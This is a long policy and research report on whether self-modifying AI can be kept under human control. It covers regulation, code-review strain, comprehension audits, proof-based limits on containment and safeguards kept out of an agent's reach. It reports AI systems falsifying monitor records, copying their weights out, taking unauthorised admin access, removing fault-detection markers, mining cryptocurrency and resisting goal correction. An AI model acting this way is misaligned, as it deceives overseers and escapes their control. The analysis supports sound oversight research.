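If Congress passed it, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the federal government test models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations before release. Developers could not release these models without taking part in the testing programme. The bill defines loss of control very broadly, based on a system's behaviour. The definition includes a system that departs from its instructions or changes its own safety rules without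 permission, so the payroll agent that deleted a database would meet it. The bill also describes superintelligence partly by its potential to modify itself in ways that escape human control.

For now, federal policy rests on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord covers AI in general, despite its name. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may spend their first month without a common standard. The commitments cover how companies organise their oversight and set no limit on compute, capability or speed.

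### China's rules and guidance

China regulates AI mainly when it reaches the public. Its binding *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require security assessments for services that could influence public opinion, but exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for stronger monitoring of AI risks but set no threshold.

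A national standards committee published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 and revised it in September 2025. The first version warned that future systems might acquire resources, replicate themselves and seek power, and the revision made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework bases its line on capability and behaviour, but it is guidance and carries no penalties of its own.

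### One unreleased model under every set of rules

Suppose an American developer with $10 billion in yearly sales trains a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and decides never to release it. In March, staff in San Francisco and Dublin start using the model as a research agent. In April, the agent writes training data for a successor and runs the training. In June, the company discovers that the successor has falsified the records its monitors rely on. In July, the successor copies its weights to a rented server and breaks into a German company's computers. The damage comes to $20 million, and nobody is hurt.

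| Rules | Where the line is | Binding? | April: retraining | June: false records | July: escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Compute, then capability; incidents for reporting | Act yes, Code no | Risk assessment, if internal use counts | New assessment, if internal use counts | Report within five days; the Commission can act |
| SB 53 | Compute, then behaviour tied to severe harm | Yes | Framework and regular summaries must cover it | Report within 15 days if catastrophic risk is materially higher | No separate report, because nobody was hurt |
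| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Compute, then behaviour | No, a bill | Would have to join federal testing | Would probably count as loss of control | Would count as loss of control |
| White House Accord | None | No | Safety team and auditor | As before | As before |
| China, if the developer were Chinese | Service to the public; capability in guidance | Measures yes, guidance no | Guidance only | Guidance only | Guidance, plus ordinary law |
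| Lawsuits | Harm that has happened | Yes | Nothing | Nothing | Possible claims |

No government requires the developer to get permission for the April retraining. SB 53 is the clearest law on that month because the developer's framework must already address internal use. It is oddly lenient about July, when the developer may have to report the earlier deception but not the escape.

Whether the EU's Act applies depends partly on the Dublin office. If only the San Francisco staff could use the agent, it would no longer be in service for the company's own use in the EU. Pistillo points out that the Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. Sending the agent's research results to Dublin might therefore bring it under the Act, but a company could avoid that too.

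Secrecy also delays the most informative document, the developer's full report to the regulator. Under the Code, this report must describe how the developer has used a model to build other models and how it plans to use AI in development over the next six months. An inspector would want this information in April, but the report is due only when the company places the model on the market, which this company never intends to do.

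### Why compute is easy to count and says little about self-modification

A developer can calculate training compute before a run begins, but no comparable calculation exists for a model's ability to improve itself. A common rule of thumb for compute is six operations per weight for each fragment of text in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 15 trillion fragments therefore needs about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the EU's figure of 10<sup>25</sup>. An inspector can check the developer's figure against the hardware, since reaching 10<sup>25</sup> takes roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about a month.

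Thresholds based on training compute can miss self-modification, which may use hardly any. The Darwin Gödel Machine used none because it rewrote only its scaffold. TTT-Discover changes weights, but if a chip costs $2 an hour, a $500 run buys less than 1/25,000 of the compute needed to reach the EU's threshold.

Small changes add up because the Act counts a model's cumulative training computation. If the model with 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations retrained itself every night with another 10<sup>21</sup>, it would reach the threshold after 1,000 nights, although its developers might have stopped understanding the changes in the first week.

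Like the limit Scher and colleagues propose, the figure becomes less effective as software improves, though the Act lets the Commission adjust it. Adjusting it would not account for the growing share of a model's ability that comes from compute used while the model is running, a shift Bollinger and colleagues describe. They suggest monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run the leading models, though this would reveal little about a model running in its developer's own data centre.

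Compute is still a reasonable filter, since a law needs some way to pick out the companies it covers, and those that could automate AI research soonest also have the largest training runs. Deciding what to measure next is harder. Stix and colleagues think that methods for regulating capabilities are still too immature, and would rather limit where a system works, what tools it has and what it may do with them. In the case above, such a rule could forbid the agent to start a training run or edit the monitoring software. An inspector could check those permissions in the company's access settings, although OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level access that nobody had given them.

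## Does human approval of each change keep people in control?

Approval keeps people in control only if the person who gives it knows what changed, understands it, has time to refuse, and can undo it. These conditions get harder to meet as AI systems produce more. In open-source AI projects, reviewers now leave less than half as many comments per line of code as they did in early 2024, and some researchers at leading laboratories say they hardly read the code. Several groups have proposed remedies, but no laboratory has tried the most demanding one, an oral examination of the people responsible for a change.

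### What approval has to include

The Beijing statement requires "explicit human approval and assistance" but defines neither. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that approving AI-written work without comprehending it is meaningless. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines oversight as understanding the process and using that understanding to control its outputs.

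Suppose the payroll company's agent submits a change with the summary "faster overtime calculation". The engineer has to know what changed, but the summary may not mention that the agent also edited a test. She has to understand the change well enough to predict, for example, the pay of a night worker whose shift crosses midnight. She also needs time to refuse it, and she has very little if 300 other changes are waiting and payday is tomorrow. Finally, the company has to be able to reverse the change. It can restore the old code in minutes, but recovering overpaid wages takes much longer.

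A change is hardest to reverse once it has affected training. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw in research code can pass into a trained model, where people may not be able to detect it and can remove it only by retraining. If that model has already written training data for its successor, the company has to repair both models.

### Eight times the code and the same reviewers

Volume alone can make human approval ineffective, as an example with illustrative numbers shows. If a team's reviewers have 40 hours a week and read 250 lines of code an hour, they can read all 10,000 lines the team writes each week. If agents then raise output to 80,000 lines, the reviewers can read only one-eighth of the code at that pace. To look at all of it, they would have to cut their time per line from 14.4 seconds to 1.8.

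Suppose also that people make one error per 1,000 lines, that agents make half as many, and that a reviewer catches 60% of the errors in the code she reads:

| Situation | Share read | Errors written | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 100% | 10 | 4 |
| Eightfold output, random sample | 12.5% | 40 | 37 |
| Eightfold output, reviewers pick the riskiest eighth, which holds half the errors | 12.5% | 40 | 28 |
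| Eightfold output, better tools double reading speed | 25% | 40 | 34 |

The team misses at least seven times as many errors as before, even though the agents are more careful than people. Automatic tests would catch some of the missed errors, as long as the agents could not change the tests.

Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of this strain in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. Human reviewers made 3.96 comments per 1,000 lines in early 2024. In June 2026, they made 1.82 per 1,000 lines on changes with no trace of AI and 1.44 on changes with some trace. These comment rates exclude accounts that submit changes in bulk.

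The monthly figures imply that reviewers wrote about twice as many comments in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024, but on more than four times as much code. Part of that growth in code came from new projects, though comments per line fell by about as much in the 332 projects that were active throughout. The share of changes that someone other than the author formally reviewed stayed near 80% where there was no trace of AI, and was 71% in June where there was. An inspector who counted approvals would therefore have seen little change, while the attention given to each line, as measured by comments, fell by more than half. For the bulk accounts, the share of changes formally reviewed fell from about half to a fifth, though it fell much less in the projects that were active throughout.

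Comments are a crude measure of understanding. A reviewer can read carefully and write nothing, and the line counts include automatically generated files that need no discussion. The search for traces of AI use misses much of it, so the study cannot show how much of the decline AI caused. Leading laboratories may also review code differently from public projects.

Evidence from inside the laboratories is anecdotal, but it suggests the problem is at least as serious there. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote that his colleagues are losing "the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive, and that he barely looks at raw code himself. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as "roon", wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago, but now have to ask a second copy of Astra to read what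 the first produced. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Three people are a small sample, and worried employees may be more likely to speak up. But Anthropic has reported a similar way of working, saying that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected its course and approved the output. A person could do this without understanding the output in detail.

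### Does relying on AI weaken the ability to check it?

More reviewers could check more changes, but they would also need the skill to find mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a job can make it harder to oversee. The operator still has to take over when the machine fails, but her skills have faded because the machine has been doing the work. At the payroll company, an engineer who had not investigated a wrong payslip for a year would have to take over when the agent could not find the fault.

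Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI help stops people from acquiring such skills in the first place. They recruited 52 developers who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio as fast as possible. Half, chosen at random, could ask a chat assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the concepts behind Trio.

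The group with AI averaged 50% and the group without it averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The gap in the paper is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but a gap of that size is still unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.01). The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a reviewer needs when something breaks. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

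Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| A few questions, then it wrote everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| It found and fixed errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Questions about concepts only | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Requests for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
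| It wrote code, then answered questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

People chose their own approach, so the high scorers may have done well because they were more curious. Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, calls the scores of a two-person group statistically meaningless. It also objects that the quiz left out writing code, where AI helps most, and that the study measured what people absorb from a 35-minute tutorial rather than whether they develop a skill. The omission matters little for oversight, since a reviewer has to read and debug code more than write it. The objection about the tutorial is stronger, because Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the task and tested people who were learning something new. They did not show that experts lose skills they already have, as Bainbridge feared.

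Other experiments had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that AI help often improves people's immediate performance but leaves them no better, or worse, at working without it later, depending on how they interact with the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had been given cheap AI help with logic puzzles were later as accurate without it as people who had received none, but they took 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92. A reviewer who slowed down in a similar way would need more time for each change as the number of changes awaiting approval grew.

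Giving the reviewer more explanation does not always help. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that developers often give more detail than people can process, and that some people then give up trying to understand it and blindly follow the AI's advice.

### A minimum level of understanding

In *Position: Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) propose a minimum level of understanding, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, below which a person's approval should no longer count as oversight. To stay above it, a person must be able to find errors in plausible output, reconstruct the reasoning behind it under time pressure, and recognise when to stop and call for help. Strength in one ability cannot make up for the lack of another.

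Lin and colleagues want institutions to test people without AI help, because someone who can explain a change only by asking the AI has not shown that she could act if the AI were wrong. A software company might plant a bug and ask an engineer to diagnose it. If staff fail such tests, the company should redesign the work so that staff have to think it through, narrow their role and add a second reviewer, or move responsibility to people who can exercise it. Otherwise, Lin and colleagues argue, the reviewer is there mainly to take the blame.

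They also claim that oversight tends to collapse suddenly. While the agent works well, it makes up for whatever its overseers have forgotten, and the loss shows only when something unusual happens. This is plausible, but they offer no measurements of such a collapse and no score at which it would occur, so each institution would have to set its own threshold.

### Examining the people as well as the code

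Bodkin and colleagues turn the idea into a procedure with consequences. Their comprehension audit resembles the oral defence of a thesis:

1. Independent auditors learn how the laboratory works and follow its research, with access to its code and plans.
2. They select a piece of work, such as a finished experiment or a change to a training recipe. They choose some at random and others because of warning signs, such as a drop in review comments.
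3. They study the work without telling the people responsible, then call a meeting at short notice so that nobody has time to cram.
4. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer.
5. The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. At least one person must be able to answer on each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge.
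6. After a failure, the laboratory pauses every release that depends on the work, including internal use, until the team can show that it understands. Repeated failures suspend the unit's right to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal, but the pause continues meanwhile.

In a fictional example, a team has built software that tests different training settings and automatically promotes the best model. People reviewed every change, and all the tests passed. An auditor asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and the team leader answers that the software excludes it. A colleague then checks the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished model could win. Nobody knows whether this has happened, and the team fails the audit. In a second example, an engineer draws a poor conclusion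 from an odd test result but passes because he can explain what he did and what he does not know. The audit therefore tests whether people understand their work, while others check whether the work is right.

### Rare faults and reluctant rivals

An obvious objection is that auditors who examine only a sample will miss rare problems. If a share *f* of all work would fail an audit, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is:

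1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding a failure. If 5% would fail, a 99% chance takes 90 audits. If 1% would fail, even a 90% chance takes about 230 audits, or over two years at two a week.

Bodkin and colleagues reply that they are targeting a general loss of understanding, which would show up in many teams at once, and that auditors can use warning signs to look for rarer cases. This is a good answer for a laboratory whose staff are gradually losing track, but a weak one if a single change could do great harm, because a team can understand its work well and still overlook one sabotaged line. For that danger, Bodkin and colleagues rely on other safeguards that limit what an untrustworthy model can do.

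The other main objection is that a laboratory that stops to make sure its staff understand their work may fall behind one that does not. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of laboratory staff's, not counting the initial training and access. The larger burdens would be the hours staff spend keeping up with their agents' work and the releases held back by failed audits.

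Bodkin and colleagues reply that independent auditors and public reports would make it harder to weaken the audits quietly, and that a laboratory's leaders have their own reasons to keep track of what they are building. They also note that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees. But neither promise includes testing what staff understand, and the proposed pilot would not require a laboratory to stop anything. They accept that the strongest protection would be an outside mandate for all competing laboratories.

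### Measuring the oversight gap

Chan and colleagues propose that companies track oversight continuously. They define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap if agents free researchers to do more checking, leave detailed logs or make fewer errors than people. It can widen the gap if agents produce more than people can review, or if the company cuts the staff who review it. The company may also use the time researchers gain to make models more capable instead of increasing oversight.

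They propose 14 metrics for automation and its effects. Several bear directly on approval:

- how far AI shapes major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run;
- how much of their time researchers spend reviewing AI output;
- how often the company's safeguards catch a model that testers have told to sabotage research;
- how many AI outputs turn out to be defective, sorted by how closely people reviewed them;
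- which actions AI systems may take without approval.

The defect count comes closest to showing whether approval helps. If work that people approved at a glance contained as many serious defects as similar work that nobody reviewed, the approval would be adding very little. The work compared has to be similar because staff probably review the riskiest changes most closely. Companies also define defects differently, and some defects take years to appear.

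Bodkin and colleagues object that none of these metrics has a threshold at which a company should stop. Their own count of review comments has no such threshold either, and they would use it only to decide where to audit. A company could therefore combine the two proposals, using the metrics to find where understanding may be slipping and an audit to decide whether work can continue.

### Keeping people in the research

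In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Meta researchers Weston and Foerster propose that people take part in the research itself instead of only approving changes. They want developers to build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors, and to create benchmarks and training data for that skill. They expect this to be safer than autonomous self-improvement because people could steer at every step, and faster because people and AI are currently good at different things.

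Shen and Tamkin's trial offers slight support. The seven people who asked the assistant only about concepts did most of the thinking themselves, scored 65%, and took only two and a half minutes longer than those who let it do everything. But a developer racing a rival might still prefer the faster method, and the time difference could be much larger with today's agents, which can work for hours without anyone asking them a question.

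Weston and Foerster present no experiment of their own. Their argument about speed also weakens over time, because they expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas, leaving people less to contribute to the research. Once collaboration slows the work down, safety would be a company's only reason to keep people involved. Weston and Foerster also expect successful co-improvement to lead to a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Its human partners would then face the same problem of approving changes they may not understand.

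## Can a system that rewrites itself be kept under control?

It is mathematically impossible for an automatic test to correctly judge every possible self-modification. It can still be possible in principle to prove that a particular change is safe, and to reject every change that lacks such a proof. But nobody can yet prove much about the AI systems that companies use, so people have to rely on safeguards the systems cannot edit and on their ability to stop them. OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026 after its safeguards failed.

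### A machine that changes only what it can prove

The strictest design for a self-modifying system is the Gödel machine, the theoretical forerunner of the Darwin Gödel Machine. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts, one that deals with the outside world and one that searches for proofs. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its environment. They also include a utility function, a formula that scores how well things are going. The machine then repeats three steps:

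1. The proof searcher produces a possible rewrite of the program and tries to prove a statement about it.
2. The statement is that installing the rewrite now would lead to higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is.
3. If the proof succeeds, the machine installs the rewrite, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

A rewrite has to be better than keeping the current program, which could still search for something better. Schmidhuber concludes that each change is the best one available, given the axioms and the initial search method. He argues that later changes are kept from doing damage because the proof for the first change must already take into account every later change it leads to.

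A Gödel machine misses some improvements because it rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is useful. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so some useful rewrites have no proof. Others have proofs that would take too long to find. Schmidhuber answers that where no proof exists, people cannot do much either. But engineers improve software every day by testing it without proof, and later systems named after the machine do the same. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues including Schmidhuber, identifies a weakness in relying on tests, since an agent's benchmark score can differ from its potential for further self-improvement.

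A proof of usefulness concerns only the utility function, so it also doesn't prove that people stay in control. If the payroll company's function counted only payslips issued on time, a Gödel machine might prove that dropping a slow human review was an improvement.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Schmidhuber's requirement that one proof cover all later changes is hard to meet because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a formal system of axioms and rules, and let □*S* mean that *T* can prove the statement *S*. Then:

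if *T* proves (□*S* → *S*), then *T* proves *S*

The part in brackets means that if *T* can prove *S*, then *S* is true, so it expresses trust in *T*'s proofs. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can therefore trust itself about a statement only when it can already prove that statement. A system that trusted itself about every statement, including "0 = 1", could prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless.

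In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to what they called tiling agents. LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes these as agents that create similar or slightly better versions of themselves, which then do the same. Suppose the payroll agent installs a change only after proving that everyone will still receive the right pay, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. It cannot check the successor's changes one by one because they don't exist yet, so it has to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same axioms, the agent would have to prove that whatever it proves itself is true, which Löb's theorem prevents. It could use weaker axioms for the successor, but then each generation would be able to prove less than the one before. This is called the Löbian obstacle.

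Several papers respond to the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor help find proofs but not act. For a system that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that most standard models of knowledge and belief run into the obstacle, and offers two logics that avoid it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers systems that make estimates and revise them when better arguments appear. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to these systems, so they might be able to trust themselves.

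The restriction on rewriting is the most useful of these today, because engineers can apply it without a new logic. The Löbian obstacle limits the assurance that a proof-based system could give about successors that reason as it does. Current AI models don't reason from fixed axioms, and the obstacle doesn't stop them from building successors.

### No test works for every program

Some researchers have drawn a stronger conclusion from logic. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, argue that no method could guarantee the containment of a superintelligence. A journal published the work in 2021. Their proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. The argument has four steps:

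1. Suppose there is a perfect harm test, which takes any program and its input and always answers correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *P*. Write a second program that runs *P* in isolation and then, if *P* ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The second program causes harm if *P* stops, and causes none if *P* runs for ever.
4. The harm test would therefore reveal whether *P* stops. Since this works for every *P*, the test would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

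Even tiny programs can be hard to predict. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, programs that write as many symbols as possible before they stop. One with only six internal states writes more than 10<sup>18267</sup> symbols. When they wrote, nobody knew whether a certain five-state program, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the best in its class.

The usual reply is that the theorem concerns a test for all programs, and people need to check only the ones they intend to run. Even Yampolskiy, who thinks attempts to contain powerful AI are unlikely to succeed, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs. Work on the busy beavers supports this reply. In 2024 an online collaboration worked out the behaviour of every five-state program and proved that none could beat the old record holder, although no single method can do this for programs of every size.

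Developers can also build programs that are easier to check. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, but they point out that engineers could still build provably aligned systems from operations already proved to be aligned. The researchers would also require every system to finish its work in a limited number of steps.

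Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They acknowledge that engineers prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but they think a superintelligence would be too general for such restrictions because its input would be the state of the whole world. The disagreement is about how general a useful AI system has to be. Engineers can prove that a payroll program adds up overtime correctly, but they cannot yet prove that a large neural network will never harm anyone, partly because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm. So the reply shows that control is not mathematically impossible, but it provides no assurance about the systems companies are building now.

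The theorem also sets a demanding standard, because the containment procedure must let every harmless program run. A more cautious procedure could prevent harm by blocking any program it couldn't confirm was harmless, but it would also block many harmless ones.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) considers a gate, an automatic procedure that accepts or rejects each proposed new version of a system. It proves that no gate can both accept every improvement and reject everything else. For any gate, there is a possible version whose behaviour depends on the gate's decision in a way that makes the decision wrong. Randomness does not help, and neither does hiding how the gate works, since the version that defeats it exists whether or not anyone can find it. A gate can still meet one of the two requirements. The Gödel machine, for example, accepts only proven improvements,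 so it misses infinitely many others.

A gate can meet both requirements if each test has a time limit and the number of proposals is fixed, because it can then run every test. But its guarantee then covers only the score within the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show that this score can rise while the system gets worse. Suppose the payroll company tests its agent on ten kinds of payslip and allows one minute for each. The first version gets all ten right but needs two minutes for each, so it scores zero. Each later version learns to do one more kind within a minute but starts getting another kind wrong. After five updates, the score has risen to five, while the number of kinds the agent can get right, given enough time, has fallen to five.

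The agent has not deceived anybody, and every update passed the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. They also note that their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person. A person may still make mistakes, but no theorem shows that mistakes are inevitable.

### Would a system protect its goals?

A self-modifying system might also change its goals. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would try not to, because its present goals are more likely to be met if its future versions share them. A chess program whose goal is to win, for example, would be less likely to win if it adopted the goal of losing. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a definite gain.

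Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that the conclusion depends on how the agent evaluates the future. They imagine an intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers that it can replace its own utility function with one that always gives the top score. They compare three kinds of agent:

| Agent | How it evaluates the future | What it does about self-modification |
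|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goals it will have at the time | Adopts the goal that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | By its present goals, without seeing that a modification would change how it acts | Has no preference, so may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | By its present goals, allowing for how its modified self would act | Keeps playing chess, because the modified version would play worse |

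Everitt and colleagues worry most about the hedonistic agent. Once every situation gives it a perfect score, it may care only about surviving to keep that score, which could make it hard to stop. Omohundro had the realistic agent in mind. Everitt and colleagues prove that if this agent starts with the best possible strategy, every modification it chooses will serve its original goals equally well.

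The realistic agent creates a different problem for control, because it will resist if its designers try to correct a mistake in its original goals. Judged by its present goals, the correction makes things worse. Even an agent designed to learn better goals over time would have a reason to stop learning. The agent's tendency to preserve its goals, which prevents drift over many generations, would therefore also prevent people from fixing them. Researchers call a system that accepts correction corrigible, and Everitt and colleagues leave open how to build one.

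Their proof assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and it does not cover an agent that keeps its goals but tampers with the information it receives, for instance by altering the program that reports who won. It also applies to perfectly rational agents with an explicit utility function, which today's language models do not have. Experiments are needed to find out whether those models protect their goals. In existing experiments, some models tried to copy themselves after learning that they would be replaced, but the situations were staged.

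### Fifty generations with a 1% risk each

Small risks add up when a system changes many times. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of keeping the behaviour its developers intended, and that the generations are independent, so that a fault in one is no more or less likely because of what happened in another. The chance that the behaviour survives *n* generations is 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. If checks catch and repair nine faults in ten, the risk per generation falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance becomes 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>:

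| Generations | No checks | Checks repair nine faults in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 500 | Under 0.01 | 0.61 |

The checks allow about ten times as many generations for the same total risk, but the risk still grows. The 99% is an illustration, because nobody has measured the real figure. The calculation is pessimistic in one respect, because it treats every fault as permanent, while people might notice one later and restore an earlier version.

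The independence assumption matters more than the exact percentage, and dropping it can raise or lower the result. If the only danger is a flaw in the data that all 50 generations share, and the chance of that flaw is 1%, the behaviour survives with probability 0.99 instead of 0.61. But if the flaw exists, every generation has it, so comparing one generation with the next will not reveal it.

Extra checks are also less useful when they share blind spots. If a second check independently caught nine in ten of the faults the first one missed, the chance of surviving 50 generations would rise from 0.95 to 0.995. The chance would stay at 0.95 if the second check missed exactly the same faults as the first, which could easily happen if the company used two copies of the same model as its reviewers.

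Dependence is most dangerous when each generation helps to build or check the next, because a faulty generation may then make further faults more likely or be worse at finding them. If the remaining risk per generation started at 0.1% and doubled every ten generations, the chance of surviving 50 generations would be about 0.73, compared with 0.95 if the risk stayed constant. A system that deliberately hid a fault could do more harm still, because checks that catch nine in ten accidental faults might catch far fewer hidden ones.

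For the total risk to stay limited however long the process runs, the risk per generation has to keep shrinking. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) makes this precise by requiring the error rates of all the generations to add up to a finite sum. For example, if the risk in generation *n* is 1% divided by *n*<sup>2</sup>, the behaviour has about a 98% chance of surviving for ever. But by the fiftieth generation, the checks would have to let through a fault no more than four times in a million.

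Scrivens argues that a classifier, which sorts changes into safe and unsafe by their features, can achieve a very low error rate only by rejecting nearly everything. With a limit of one expected mistake over a million proposed changes, the best classifier would accept about 87 useful changes. A verifier, which accepts a change only after proving it safe, could accept about 500,000.

The size of that gap depends on how far apart safe and unsafe changes are on the classifier's measure. The figure of 87 assumes a distance of one standard deviation. At four, the same formula gives more than 200,000. But in the three systems that Scrivens measured, the distance was below 0.1, which would make classification even harder.

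The simplest verifier accepts new weights only if they are so close to a known safe version that the system's behaviour cannot have crossed into the unsafe region. On GPT-2, a small model, it accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones. That result relied on an unproven estimate of how strongly the model's behaviour responds to changes in its weights. Somebody also has to define the unsafe region mathematically, so the problem of defining harm remains.

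*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise that replaces proofs with statistical tests and sets an error budget for the whole process. A company might accept a 5% chance of ever installing a change that was not an improvement. It could allow 2.5% for the first decision and 1.25% for the second, halving the allowance each time so that the total never exceeded 5%. The tenth decision would get about 0.005%, so its test would need much stronger evidence. The guarantee holds only if the tests are valid, and it covers only what they measure.

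### Safeguards the system cannot edit

Leading AI systems have no such guarantees, so their developers also have to limit what the systems can do. These limits are weak if the system can change them, for example when they are part of the scaffold that an agent edits. An agent that is not hostile but is trying to work faster may remove a slow check as it would any other slow code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent raised its score by removing the markers used to detect faked tool calls.

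Good behaviour learned in training is also a safeguard inside the system, because it depends on the weights. If the system produces its own training data, the next round of training may weaken that behaviour even if no one edits the safety code.

The payroll company could put the same safeguards in two different places:

| Safeguard | Inside the agent's reach | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Files in the folder that the agent edits | A server that only named engineers can change |
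| Records of what the agent did | A log that the agent writes | A separate log, which other software writes and the agent cannot alter |
| Limits on access | Instructions not to open certain files | An account without permission to open them |
| Emergency stop | A command that the agent's own software carries out | A control that cuts off the model's output or its computers |

To achieve what the right-hand column describes, the company has to do more than move files. It has to apply the same limits to every successor of the agent, and no successor should inherit passwords or permissions from its parent. It needs a rule for what happens when a safeguard breaks, and the safest is to stop the agent until somebody repairs the safeguard. Its engineers should also test the stop from time to time by triggering it.

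It also matters who writes the safeguards. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, and a company that works this way could easily have an AI system write the software meant to restrain its successors. A safeguard that an agent can't reach today can still contain a fault that an earlier version of the agent put there. Keeping safeguards out of the agent's reach therefore requires people, or at least a separately trained system, to write and review their code. A permission system can be much smaller and simpler than the agent it restrains, so a person has a better chance of understanding it.

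Safeguards outside an AI system have worked in practice. A cloud firewall revealed that the agent ROME was mining cryptocurrency, which the developers had failed to notice. But an agent with administrator-level access may be able to change safeguards that its designers thought were separate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face obtained such access, which OpenAI had not meant them to have. Tao (2025), in *The Decision Path to Control AI Risks Completely*, accordingly wants controls both inside and outside the system, with limits on its access to resources as a backup for its built-in rules.

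### OpenAI's pauses and the 35-second stop

OpenAI moved more of its safeguards outside its models after two failures in 2026. On 18 August, the company announced that it was slowing down model development because of the attack on Hugging Face and concerns about Astra's hacking abilities. It also shifted resources towards safety, according to Heath (2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused only some of its training (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*).

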